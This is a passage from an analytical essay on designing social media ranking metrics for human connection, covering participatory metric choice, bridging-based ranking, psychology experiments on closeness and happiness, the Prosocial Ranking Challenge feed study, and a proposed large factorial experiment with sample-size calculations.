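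The method would be harder to use for connection. Participants in Pittsburgh disagreed about how much weight to give distance and poverty, but both were already recorded in a database. The researchers kept only the factors that people mentioned often and that had reliable data. If a platform asked people what makes a friend close, somebody might say "she'd come if I rang at three in the morning", but the platform has no data on that. A vote could settle whether candour matters more than warmth, but the company would still have only comments and viewing times to put into the formula.

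Voting can at least expose wrong assumptions about what other people value. The charity's staff assumed volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models showed that many of them didn't. A platform's engineers may be just as wrong about what grandparents or teenagers want from each other.

### A metric for each group

A company can also give each group its own measure and decide later how to combine them. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for this. For a music service, the groups would include listeners, musicians, songwriters who earn royalties, music venues, the company itself and perhaps a regulator. The evaluators interview members of each group about what they value, turn the answers into specific goals and choose a metric for each goal. Then they show results to people from that group, who judge whether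 the metric represents their goal and separates good outcomes from bad ones.

One of their hypothetical examples comes close to connection. A musician wants to build a community of people who appreciate her work. The service defines her audience as everyone who plays her songs more than a certain number of times a month, and then calculates:

audience-building score = new listeners who finished a recommended song / size of her existing audience

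A singer with 200 regular listeners who gains 30 such new ones scores 0.15, while a star with two million regulars and 20,000 new listeners scores 0.01. Burke and colleagues point out that a high score shows that the service is introducing the singer to people who might become fans, but doesn't prove that the audience is growing. The score is even weaker evidence of community, because the 30 new listeners can hear a song to the end without ever talking to the singer or one another.

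The singer would probably notice this if someone showed her the figures, so it helps to have each group check its own metric. But she can judge only whether the metric matches what she wants. The company would still need to ask her listeners how close they feel to each other, because she can't know that.

Separate metrics also reveal losses that an average hides. Suppose a new feed raises closeness by 0.3 points among the 90 per cent of users who live near their friends and lowers it by 0.9 among the 10 per cent who have emigrated. The average rises by 0.27 − 0.09 = 0.18, and a company that looked only at the average would release the feed. A separate figure for emigrants would at least prompt debate about whether to release it.

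### Approval from people who usually disagree

Weighted votes let a big group outvote a small one. Bridging-based ranking instead favours items that win approval from groups that normally disagree. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define the aim of bridging as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides. People can approve of a post without agreeing with it, for example because they think an opponent's argument is fair.

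In the simplest version, an item's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, write the rule for statements that people vote on:

score(s) = the minimum of a(s, G) over all groups G

Here a(s, G) is the proportion of group G that agrees with statement s. The table applies the same rule to four posts on an imaginary site where 70 per cent of users lean left and 30 per cent lean right:

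| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Overall approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy falls off a sofa | 85% | 83% | 84% | 83 |
| Jibe at a right-wing politician | 90% | 10% | 66% | 10 |
| Plan for a safer school crossing | 62% | 58% | 61% | 58 |
| A woman's news that her father has died | 40% | 38% | 39% | 38 |

The rule moves the jibe from second place to last, as intended, whereas Facebook's 2018 metric would have scored it higher because of the quarrel underneath it. But the puppy comes first, and Ovadya and Thorburn warn of nearly the same problem, that promoting puppy videos could increase cross-group approval without improving political discussion. The news of the death scores poorly because most strangers have no particular reaction to it, though it may be the most important post of the year for the dozen people who knew the man.

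X uses a subtler version for Community Notes, a feature that lets users add context to misleading posts. It doesn't require anyone to define the groups in advance. The software looks at how people have rated many notes and fits this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general appeal + (rater's position × note's slant)

The last term accounts for ratings that people give because a note suits their side, which leaves the note's general appeal. X shows a note only if this appeal is high enough. Suppose the first two terms are zero, and raters sit at either +1 or −1. A partisan note with an appeal of 0.1 and a slant of 0.8 gets 0.9 from the first side and −0.7 from the other. A fairer note with an appeal of 0.5 and a slant of 0.1 gets 0.6 and 0.4. If nine raters in ten are on the first side, the partisan note has the better average (0.74 against 0.58), but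 the fairer note has the higher appeal. *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the feature's original name, reports survey evidence that people of varied politics found the notes chosen by this method more helpful than those chosen by a method without bridging.

Konya and colleagues used both methods with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. Participants wrote statements anonymously and voted on each other's. A language model condensed the statements with the broadest support, and participants voted again. At least 84 per cent of the participants on every side supported the final statements, which included demands to world leaders.

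That is remarkable agreement in wartime, even among people who were already working for peace. But two people can support the same demand to world leaders and have no wish to meet. Bridging scores are decent evidence that both sides can accept a text, but they reveal little about whether reading it makes people feel closer to anyone else. Sociologists distinguish bonding ties, between similar people, from bridging ties, between people who differ. Much of what people value in friends and family is bonding, which cross-group approval wasn't designed to measure.

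Bridging may still help connection indirectly. A brother and sister who vote for different parties will probably find it easier to stay on good terms if their feeds contain fewer insults to each other's side. A platform could therefore use a bridging score to screen out contempt and a different measure to find the posts that matter to friends. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tried bridging on live feeds, using a language model to guess what average Republicans and Democrats would both value.

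Somebody also has to decide which divisions between groups the metric should consider. Ovadya and Thorburn note that people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that expresses it would score well. Adding the minority as a third group would fix this case. But with many groups, a low figure for just one can give a good item a low overall score, and that figure may be wrong, because people vote on only a few statements and software estimates the rest. Konya and colleagues added the Community Notes method partly for this reason.

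### Are several metrics harder to game?

Ovadya and Thorburn expect the best results from a broad set of metrics that cover different aspects of the goal. The idea is that a publisher who can easily fake replies would struggle to also fake friends' ratings and cross-group approval. One objection is that a ranking has to put posts in one order, so the company must combine its metrics, and the combination is again a single target.

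Suppose a company scores each measure out of 100 and gives replies a weight of 0.4, friends' ratings 0.3 and cross-group approval 0.3:

| Post | Replies | Friends' ratings | Cross-group approval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary news from a friend | 50 | 70 | 60 | 59.0 |
| Bait | 90 | 45 | 50 | 64.5 |
| Milder bait | 75 | 56 | 56 | 63.6 |

The bait wins despite doing worse on two of the three measures, because replies are easy to produce and make up for the other two. A publisher therefore only needs to fake whichever measure is easiest.

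As an alternative, Burke and colleagues describe turning some metrics into minimum requirements. If a post needs at least 55 for both friends' ratings and cross-group approval, the bait is disqualified. The publisher then writes the milder bait, which just clears both minimums and still beats the ordinary news. So the reply is right that any fixed rule remains a target, but the gaming does less damage, since friends rate the winning post 56 instead of 45.

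Using several metrics gives less protection if they go wrong for the same reasons. If four measures each have an error with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors are unrelated, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 5. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 7.9, and most of the benefit of averaging is lost. Flattery and puppies raise a post's replies, ratings and approval together, so adding more measures of how much people like a post won't correct for them. Asking friends a month later whether they have spoken might help.

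It also helps to leave some measures out of the formula. Burke and colleagues point out that a company can evaluate a recommender from several groups' points of view without feeding all the results back into the algorithm. A measure that nobody is rewarded for raising can show when the rewarded scores have stopped meaning much, as the federal reading test did in Kentucky. Involving several groups also gives people outside the ranking team a reason to check the results. Parents who have their own measure of family conversation will complain when it falls, even if the combined score is at a record high.

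However, publishing the figures carries a risk. Burke and colleagues warn that creators could manipulate the system if they had detailed information about how it treats their work, and they regard safe disclosure as an unsolved problem.

### Who takes part and who can overrule them

The people who ate the food in Pittsburgh had no vote. Employees of the pantries and shelters spoke for them because, according to Lee and colleagues, these clients generally didn't know how the food reached them and the charity didn't have their contact details. The other participants had answered an email, and all but one were white. A platform that recruited through its own app would likewise miss people who had quit and people who had never joined, such as the boy in the bath photos.

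Choosing participants by lot can reduce this bias. The Citizens' Assembly on Democratic Expression's *Recommendations to Strengthen Canada's Response to New Digital Technology* (2021) came from a process designed to invite more than 12,000 Canadians and then draw 42 members at random from the volunteers. No platform picked the members, although people with no interest in the subject can still decline the invitation.

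Whoever writes the list of options can also affect which metric wins. Suppose 60 people think a survey is the best measure of connection and 40 prefer counting replies. The survey wins by 60 Borda points to 40. The company then adds a third option, replies plus likes, which everyone ranks just below replies. The survey now gets 60 × 2 = 120 points and replies get 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140, so replies win without anyone changing their mind. The options may also all be bad. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?*, a study of algorithms that assign pupils to schools, argues that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part.

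Deliberating in a panel gives people more room to do that. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) ran three online assemblies with Meta in which more than 250 Facebook users from five countries heard from experts, talked in groups and voted. They considered what Meta should do about climate posts that mislead without making a claim fact-checkers could disprove. All three assemblies preferred informing users, for instance with labels. Participants generally opposed moving such posts down the feed because they thought it would reduce discussion.

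The participants suggested refinements to the options, such as firmer action against people who claim expertise without evidence. But the assemblies only reviewed a rule about one kind of content, and no platform seems to have let a citizens' panel set the objective of its ranking. Meta also decided what to do with the advice. It told BIT that the lessons had gone into several ongoing projects, including a climate information tool, so it is hard to tell what Meta would have done without the advice.

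Voting by models also remains mostly a proposal. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that people who contribute parts of an AI system could govern it by a Borda vote like the one in Pittsburgh, but the researchers assembled and ran their test systems themselves.

At 412 Food Rescue, the software lists the top twelve recipients and a dispatcher makes the final choice. Nearly all the participants liked this, because a dispatcher may know things the algorithm doesn't take into account, such as who loves peaches and bakes pies with them. A social media executive can also overrule the algorithm, and may do so when a better feed reduces visits. Facebook did this with a feed that showed fewer of the posts users called bad for the world.

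Outsiders can sometimes limit that power, as the court order limiting teenagers' time on Facebook and Instagram has done. But a judge can far more easily check whether an app shuts at midnight than whether a company has given closeness enough weight.

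## Experiments on producing connection and meaning

If aiming for closeness prevents it, experiments that ask people to get close should fail. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades, mostly with no platform involved, and have also tested whether people who pursue happiness end up less happy. A large study from March 2026 altered people's social media feeds for six months. It targeted political hostility but also asked users about connection.

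### Forty-five minutes with a stranger

The psychologist Arthur Aron wanted to create closeness in the laboratory so that researchers could study it without waiting for people to make friends. In 1997 Aron, Melinat and colleagues described a procedure for this, now often called Fast Friends, in *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*. They paired strangers from a large psychology class and gave each pair three sets of questions, with 15 minutes for each set. The partners took turns reading the questions aloud, and both answered each one. The first question asked whom they would most like as a dinner guest. By the third set, the questions included when they had last cried in front of somebody.

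Other pairs spent the same 45 minutes on small talk. The questions on their slips included how they had celebrated Halloween and what was good and bad about artificial Christmas trees.

Afterwards the students moved apart and rated their closeness on two 1-to-7 scales. On one, they chose among seven pairs of circles, labelled for themselves and their partner, that overlapped by increasing amounts. On the other, they rated how close the relationship was compared with their other relationships and with other people's. The average of the two scales was 4.06 after the personal questions and 3.25 after small talk, a gap of 0.88 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical pair in the first group felt closer than about four in five pairs in the second. With only 50 pairs, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

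The paper describes a single instruction sheet, which told students that their task was to get close to their partner. The small-talk pairs were therefore apparently trying to get close too, but they didn't become as close, so what people did together mattered more than their goal.

A later experiment in the same paper tests the by-product claim more directly. All 69 pairs answered the personal questions, but only half were told to get close. The other half read that the study was about "dyadic interaction" (interaction in pairs) and that they should just follow the instructions. Both halves ended up about equally close. If aiming at closeness undermined it, the first half should have ended up clearly less close.

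The experiment could have missed a small amount of harm, because a study of this size has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation. The instruction also seems to have affected introverts and extraverts differently. Without it, pairs of extraverts became much closer than pairs of introverts, but with it the two groups became almost equally close. Aron and colleagues think the explicit goal may have helped introverts feel that they were good at the task. But since the instruction made no difference overall, it may also have made extraverts less close. Both explanations are uncertain because there were only 14 extravert pairs and 23 introvert pairs.

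The result counts heavily against the strong claim but is compatible with the weaker one, that people have to care about something besides closeness. A student whose partner is describing her worst memory has something besides closeness to attend to, whatever his instructions were, and nobody asked the pairs to check halfway through how close they had become.

In another experiment, Aron and colleagues matched some of 71 pairs so that they didn't disagree about anything important to them, and told some that they would probably like each other. Neither detectably affected closeness. The matching may have had no effect because the questions never revealed the disagreements. Still, the result bears on what a recommender can do, because a feed mostly chooses whom and what to show a person, and in this experiment the choice of partner mattered less than the conversation.

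Researchers have used the procedure many times since, usually to study something else. *Closeness and other affiliative outcomes generated from the Fast Friends procedure* notes that few of them have compared it with other activities, as the original study did. Michael Kardas, Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley (2021) provide some independent support. In two of their experiments, people had a deep conversation and a shallow one with strangers, and felt more connected to the partner in the deep one. People had also expected deep conversations to be more awkward than they were.

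### Talking on the train

In an earlier field experiment on a similar question, Epley and Juliana Schroeder (2014) asked some commuters around Chicago to talk to a stranger on the way to work, some to sit alone and some to travel as they normally did. They told the talkers to try to make a connection and learn something interesting about the other person. The talkers reported the most pleasant journeys, and the people who sat alone reported the least pleasant. Other commuters, asked to predict the results, expected the reverse. Schroeder, Epley and Donald Lyons later found similar results on trains in the London area.

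Somebody else gave these commuters an explicit aim, and it didn't spoil the conversation. However, the main outcome was how pleasant the journey was, and a chat can be pleasant without bringing anyone close. Gillian Sandstrom and Elizabeth Dunn (2014) measured something nearer to connection. They asked customers at a coffee shop either to have a real exchange with the barista or to be as efficient as possible. Those who chatted were in a better mood and felt a stronger sense of belonging.

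The experience of the person approached matters too. In Epley and Schroeder's waiting-room experiment, the people who were spoken to enjoyed the conversation as much as those instructed to start one, but they didn't know about the instructions. Stocker's hospital patient was also happy with Smith's visit until he found out why Smith had come. To test whether such knowledge does any damage, the researchers would need to add a stage in which they told the second person about the instructions.

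### Treating loneliness

People who join a programme for loneliness usually know its purpose, and researchers judge the programme by a loneliness score. These programmes therefore aim openly at connection and have a measure of it as their target, so they should fail if the strong claim is right.

Programmes to reduce loneliness do seem to help. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) combines 280 studies. In the 122 that randomly assigned people to a programme or a comparison group, loneliness was lower by 0.50 standard deviations in the weeks after the programme. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, the average participant would be less lonely than about 69 per cent of the comparison group. The improvement was slightly smaller (0.38) in studies without a comparison group, which usually overstate a treatment's effect, so weak designs don't explain the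 result. In the 72 studies that followed people for one to six months, the benefit was about as large as it was in the short term.

The reviewers nevertheless rated their confidence in these estimates as low or very low. One general difficulty with such trials is that people know whether they are getting help. A woman who has spent ten weeks with a kind therapist may feel she ought to report some progress, a pressure that women on the waiting list don't face.

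Psychological treatments did best, ahead of social skills training and efforts to provide people with more company or support. According to a media release on Scimex, cognitive behavioural therapy was particularly effective. It deals with beliefs such as a lonely person's assumption that others will reject her. Someone who stops watching for signs of rejection can pay more attention to the person she is talking to. If this is how the therapy works, it fits the weaker version of the by-product argument well, because the patient wants to be less lonely and achieves this partly by checking on herself less.

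*What works to reduce loneliness* (Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) also puts psychological therapy near the top, along with structured social activities. A weekly choir, for example, gives a widower a tenor part to think about.

According to the Scimex release, programmes delivered only digitally also tended to do less well than those in person. That is a warning for platforms, but it doesn't settle much about feeds, because an online course for lonely people and a feed that shows a woman her cousin's news have little in common beyond being on a screen.

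### Chasing happiness

The best experimental evidence for the by-product view is about happiness. In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating* (Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein, 2003), people listened to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which is neither plainly cheerful nor plainly sad. Those who tried to feel as happy as they could and those who kept rating their happiness as the music played both ended up less happy than those who just listened.

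One explanation from Schooler and colleagues is that a person who pursues happiness starts to treat the music as a means to it, and people enjoy things less as a means than for their own sake. Many earlier experiments had found that people lose interest in a task they like once somebody pays them for it. Counting can also make an activity less enjoyable. Jordan Etkin (2016) had people colour in shapes and showed some of them how many they had finished. Those people coloured more shapes but enjoyed it less. An app that counted the messages between friends could have the same effect.

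Iris Mauss and colleagues (2011) tested disappointment as a different explanation. Women read an invented newspaper article that praised the benefits of happiness, or a similar article that praised something else, and then watched a film clip. After a happy clip, those who had read about happiness felt less happy than the others, apparently because they were disappointed with how they felt. After a sad clip, when nobody expected to feel happy, there was no such difference.

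Disappointment doesn't defeat most goals. A student who wants top marks may study harder because he is disappointed with a B. But a person who wants to be happy moves further from that goal when she is disappointed with her mood. Closeness seems to fall in between, since a man disappointed by an evening with his brother may withdraw or may ring him the next day.

Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon (2013) also had people try to feel happier while listening to music. Trying worked when the music was cheerful, but not when it was Stravinsky. In a second experiment, people listened to cheerful music over two weeks, and those who were trying to become happier gained more happiness than those who weren't. So the harm that Schooler and colleagues found may depend on giving people music that is unlikely to make them happier.

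How people pursue happiness also matters. Brett Ford and colleagues (2015) found that people who valued happiness highly had lower well-being in the United States but higher well-being in Russia and East Asia, where they were more likely to seek it with other people. Julia Rohrer and colleagues (2018) asked Germans how they might become more satisfied with their lives. Only those whose plans involved other people, such as seeing more of their family, were more satisfied a year later. These are correlations, but they are consistent with the weaker claim, since someone who plans to see more of her family has chosen something to care about besides her own mood.

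Felicia Zerwas and colleagues (2024) separated wanting to be happy from worrying about whether one is happy enough, which earlier questionnaires had mixed together. Only the worrying was associated with lower well-being. If closeness works the same way, a platform can do little harm by helping people who want to see more of their friends, but it can do more harm by giving them a score they can fall short of.

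But none of these experiments asked people to pursue closeness. Mauss and colleagues came nearest in another study (2012), where they led people to value happiness and those people became lonelier. The researchers attributed this to the self-centred way many Westerners think of happiness. Wanting to be closer to somebody is less self-centred, and trying to get closer did not harm Aron's pairs.

### Searching for meaning

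There seems to be no comparable experiment on meaning, in which researchers lead some people to value or monitor the meaning in their lives and then check whether they feel less of it. Michael Steger's questionnaire does measure both how much people search for meaning and how much they feel they have. Americans who search more tend to report having less. This could be because searching reduces meaning, as the by-product view suggests, or because people search for meaning when they lack it. In Japan, Steger and colleagues found that people who searched more reported more meaning, so searching doesn't reduce it everywhere.

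William Breitbart and colleagues (2015) tested whether group therapy could increase the sense of meaning in patients with advanced cancer. They randomly assigned 253 patients to either an ordinary support group or a group therapy that drew on Viktor Frankl's work, in which patients talked about sources of meaning such as their families, their work and the attitude they took to their illness. Patients in the therapy that drew on Frankl improved more on a scale of spiritual well-being that includes the sense that life has meaning.

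This is evidence that people can deliberately raise the feeling. It is also consistent with Frankl's view, because a patient describing how she taught her grandson to fish isn't asking herself whether her life feels meaningful.

It is harder to test whether a person's life is actually meaningful. Laura King and colleagues (2006) found that people rate their lives as more meaningful after an experimenter puts them in a good mood, although a few minutes in a laboratory can hardly have made their lives more worthwhile. A platform might therefore raise its users' meaning scores just by cheering them up.

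### Six months of altered feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested five new ways of ranking posts with 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit or X from September 2024 to February 2025. A Chrome extension intercepted the first few dozen posts before they appeared on the screen and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The control group saw the platform's own ranking, but its posts also went through the server so that both groups had the same delay.

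The researchers chose two of the five methods themselves and three through a competition:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and respect, as judged by software.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, threats and outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts, mostly with ones that went against political type, such as a well-known conservative supporting a Democrat.
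- Diverse Approval applied a bridging rule, replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics.

The table shows changes relative to the control group. Polarisation here means how much warmer people feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's. Polarisation and the index of experiences are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

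| Feed | Polarisation | Experiences | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
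| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

The new feeds reduced polarisation, but by a very small amount. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap in warmth between the two parties shrank by 1.5 points from about 40. The researchers estimate that American polarisation rises by about 0.6 points a year, so the feeds undid roughly two and a half years of that rise. They think the effect would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, because politicians and publishers would have a reason to change what they post.

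Well-being did not measurably change. The estimated effect was −0.003 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out an effect much larger than 0.04 in either direction. Platform staff had likewise told Cunningham and colleagues that ranking has little effect on such broad measures.

The changes in time are small in minutes but amount to about 7 per cent of the average time on Facebook and 11 per cent on X. The increase on X does not fit well with the revenue explanation, which assumes that people use a more considerate feed less. But the pooled figures for time are almost identical to those for the two Uprank Bridging feeds alone, so they may mainly reflect those two. The unweighted average across all five feeds is a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. More time also does not prove that people were better off, since their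 reported experiences got slightly worse overall.

That decline is the result that bears most directly on connection, but it is hard to interpret. The index consists of four questions from the Neely Center's survey, asked about each platform. They ask whether, in the past two weeks, the user had a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, saw something that affected them negatively, or saw something bad for the world. The researchers preregistered connection as a separate outcome but reported it only as part of the index, because the four questions come from a single survey.

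The combined figure doesn't reveal which way connection went. Suppose the index were a plain average of the four answers, each in standard deviations and scored so that higher is better. Here are two ways to get nearly the same result:

| Question | If connection rose | If only connection fell |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful connection | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| Learned something useful | −0.04 | 0 |
| Affected negatively | −0.08 | 0 |
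| Bad for the world | −0.08 | 0 |
| Average | −0.038 | −0.038 |

There is some reason to suspect that unwelcome political posts caused most of the drop, and that a company that wanted to bring people together would be wrong to be pleased with the first feed or alarmed by the second. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the drop, and both put posts from accounts that users didn't follow into their feeds. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the project's own account of the results, suggests that news about the other party may simply be "kind of a downer" and adds that users hadn't tried out the new rankings beforehand.

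None of the five feeds was designed to bring friends closer. The two that scored wording come nearest, since they favoured compassion and personal stories. But the software scored only the text, not who wrote it, so a stranger's moving story about his dog could outrank a short message from a user's sister. Neither feed detectably improved people's experiences. The researchers had also planned to reward nuance, but dropped it when they found that the software's score was a poor proxy that mostly reflected comment length. Facebook's 2018 metric had rewarded long comments too.

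The experiment also covered only part of people's time online, because it couldn't change what they saw on their phones. The extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites, while roughly half the participants said they spent more than an hour and a half a day on social media. Even a feed that did bring friends together might not have had a detectable effect with so little exposure.

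Only 3,739 people, about 40 per cent of the sample, completed the final survey in January 2025. People with new feeds were no more likely to drop out than people in the control group, so the comparison between the two is probably fair. But the results may not hold for everyone else. The researchers approached more than 250,000 people to find their sample, and those who let strangers alter their feeds for months and then answer a survey about it are unlikely to be typical.

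So the study can't confirm or refute the by-product claim about connection, but it offers some evidence that a designer can achieve an aim without users adopting it, as the dinner host did. The researchers wanted to reduce people's hostility to their opponents, and it fell a little while users were just reading their feeds. But warmth towards millions of strangers who vote differently is not much like closeness to a particular person.

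### From forty-five minutes to a friendship

Aron's students reported surprisingly high closeness, averaging 3.82 on the scale with the circles. Other students at the same university averaged 4.65 when they rated the closest relationship in their lives. Taken literally, the ratings mean that after three-quarters of an hour, the typical stranger in the experiment felt closer to their partner than about 30 per cent of the other students felt to the person closest to them.

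The scale probably didn't mean the same thing to both groups. A student who has just heard a stranger's most painful memory may choose heavily overlapping circles because she is comparing the conversation with other first conversations. Aron and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They ask whether the closeness is real and answer "Yes and no". They think the feeling resembles what friends feel, but doubt that the procedure produces loyalty, dependence or commitment.

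Seven weeks after one of the experiments, students reported on what had happened since in 58 of the pairs. Of these, 57 per cent had talked again, 35 per cent had done something together and 37 per cent had sat together in class. The figures are encouraging, but the partners were taking the same course and would have run into each other anyway. There was no comparison group to show how many would have talked again without the experiment.

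Friendship also takes far more time. Jeffrey Hall (2019) asked students and people who had recently moved house about somebody they had met, and estimated that becoming close friends took more than 200 hours together. The laboratory session lasted less than 0.5 per cent of that. In the remaining hours, friends learn things they could not learn from a list of questions, such as whether the other person still turns up when it is inconvenient.

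Someone who holds the by-product view could therefore concede that a brief feeling of closeness can be produced deliberately, and defend the view for friendship alone. On this account, a researcher can quickly make two strangers feel close, but they will become friends only if they come to want each other's company for its own sake. That may well be true, but it isn't much of an objection to trying, because somebody could still have arranged for the strangers to meet, and they could have come hoping to make a friend.

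## Studies that could separate the explanations

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that ranks a feed to bring friends closer and then measures the friendships a year later. Such an experiment could also help explain why Facebook's metric failed. Researchers could vary whether the company improves its proxy, stops protecting its revenue, optimizes harder for the metric or tells users what the feed is for, because the rival explanations imply different results for these changes.

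### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how each view implies the system will affect how close friends feel to each other. Closeness is judged by a held-out measure, which the system is never optimized to raise. The predictions are reconstructions, since few people who hold these views have stated them in this form.

| Explanation | Better proxy | No revenue limit | Heavier optimisation | Users told the aim |
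|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-product, strong version: targeting connection defeats it | No gain | No gain | No gain, or a loss | No gain, or a loss |
| By-product, weaker version: harm starts when users adopt the aim | Gain | Possible gain | Loss once users notice what the feed rewards | Loss, especially if they see a score |
| Counting at scale loses what matters | Small gain | Little change | Proxy rises while closeness stalls or falls | Little change unless they see a score |
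| The proxies were crude | Clear gain | Little change | Loss with a crude proxy, gain with a good one | Little change |
| Revenue overrode the metrics | Little gain while the limit stays | Clear gain if the proxy is good | Little change while the limit stays | Little change |

If the revenue explanation is right, a study that changed only the proxy or only the revenue limit could easily miss it. A better proxy won't help much if the company rejects every ranking that costs it money, and removing that limit won't help if a poor proxy still makes the feed promote quarrels. Researchers therefore have to test both good and bad proxies, each with and without the limit.

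### Building the experiment

The researchers ask each participant to name five people they want to stay close to. They also ask those five, in confidence, how close they feel to the participant. They do this before assigning any feeds, because a new feed could change which friends come to mind.

Next the researchers build two proxies. The crude one predicts long comments, much as Facebook's 2018 formula did. The better one, trained on friends' own answers, predicts whether a post contains news that the writer's close friends would be sorry to miss. Before the main study, they check on a few thousand people that the better proxy goes up with closeness on both sides and doesn't go up when friends quarrel. If it fails, the study would only compare two crude proxies.

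Half the feeds have a revenue floor, so they cannot reduce the time people spend on the site by more than 1 per cent. The software looks for the ranking with the highest proxy score within that limit. The other feeds have no limit.

The researchers also vary how strongly each feed optimises for its proxy, which makes up either 20 or 80 per cent of the ranking score. A feed with a revenue floor may have to stop short of 80 per cent, so the researchers record the weight it reached. The study uses a factorial design, which tests every combination of the two proxies, two revenue rules and two weights. This makes eight feeds, and a ninth group keeps the ordinary feed.

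Two further groups get the feed with the better proxy, no floor and the lighter weight. One group reads that the feed is meant to bring them closer to people they know. The other gets the same message and a weekly closeness score. Everyone else gets an equally prominent notice that mentions only a study of feeds. There is little evidence on how such messages affect people. Cunningham and colleagues found very few examples of companies measuring whether explanations of a ranking kept users coming back. One platform said it kept users coming back by telling them which of their contacts had clicked on something.

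After six months, everyone goes back to the ordinary feed. Six months later, the researchers ask participants and the people they named how close they feel to each other, and use the lower of the two ratings for each pair. They also ask whether the pair have met, phoned or written in the past month, and give participants a loneliness questionnaire. Nobody uses these answers to train the software, and the ranking team doesn't see them until the study ends.

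Friendships between people in different groups can distort the comparison. If Ann's new feed prompts her to write to Ben, who still has the ordinary feed, both may feel closer, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The researchers can reduce this problem by giving whole circles of friends the same feed.

Publishers are harder to include in the experiment. It would miss how they adapt to a new ranking, as Facebook's own tests did before the 2018 launch. To capture this, a company could introduce the feed in some countries several months before others and compare what publishers post. Only a handful of countries could be compared, but a study that ignored these changes would make heavy optimisation look safer than it is.

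### Which results would count against each view

Here are some invented results for the eight feeds, averaged over the two weights. They show the change in closeness compared with the ordinary feed, in standard deviations:

| Proxy | With revenue floor | No revenue floor |
|---|---|---|
| Long comments | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| News that friends would miss | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The better proxy adds 0.01 with the floor and 0.05 without it. The difference of 0.04 is called an interaction, and here it would mean that Facebook needed both a better proxy and a willingness to lose some revenue.

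This result would refute the strong by-product argument, because the company aimed at connection and increased it. The weaker version would be less plausible if people who saw a weekly score became just as close as people who didn't know about the aim.

The crude-proxy view would be weaker if the better proxy didn't outperform long comments even without a floor. The revenue explanation would be weaker if removing the floor made no difference to the feed with the better proxy, at least for the amount of lost time the study allowed.

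Nguyen's argument about lost context is harder to refute. He accepts that rough measures can help with large populations, so a small gain would be compatible with his view. But if weighting the better proxy more heavily kept raising closeness on the held-out measures, the lost context would seem to matter less than he thinks.

One clear success would disprove the claim that every metric of connection must fail. A failure would prove much less, since people who blame the proxies could always say that the proxy needed more work. To rule out that reply, they should state before the study how well a proxy must do in the preliminary check to count as good, and then accept the outcome.

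### How many people it would take

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 0.05 requires about 6,300 people per group, and detecting one of 0.03 requires about 17,400.

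Ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so ordinary experiments seldom detect these effects. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no effect of the 2018 metric on well-being. The survey included a comparison group that had gone without the new ranking for six months, and how much the result rules out depends on the size of that group. The survey could have reliably detected an effect of about 0.02 with 50,000 people in each group, or about 0.04 if only 5,000 people had kept the old ranking.

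Detecting an interaction takes more people than detecting a simple difference of the same size. To detect an interaction of 0.03, the researchers need about 34,800 people in each of the four cells in the table of invented results. Each cell combines a light and a heavy feed, so each feed needs at least 17,400 people. Across all eleven groups, about 191,000 people would have to finish the study. If only 40 per cent finished, as in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, nearly 480,000 would have to start.

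Adjusting for people's answers to the first round of questions can reduce these numbers. If people's closeness at the start has a correlation of 0.7 with their closeness a year later, the adjustment removes about half the variation, and the study would have to enroll roughly 245,000 people. But assigning whole circles of friends, rather than individuals, could cancel that reduction. With circles of 20 people and a correlation of 0.05 between members' results, the study needs nearly twice as many participants.

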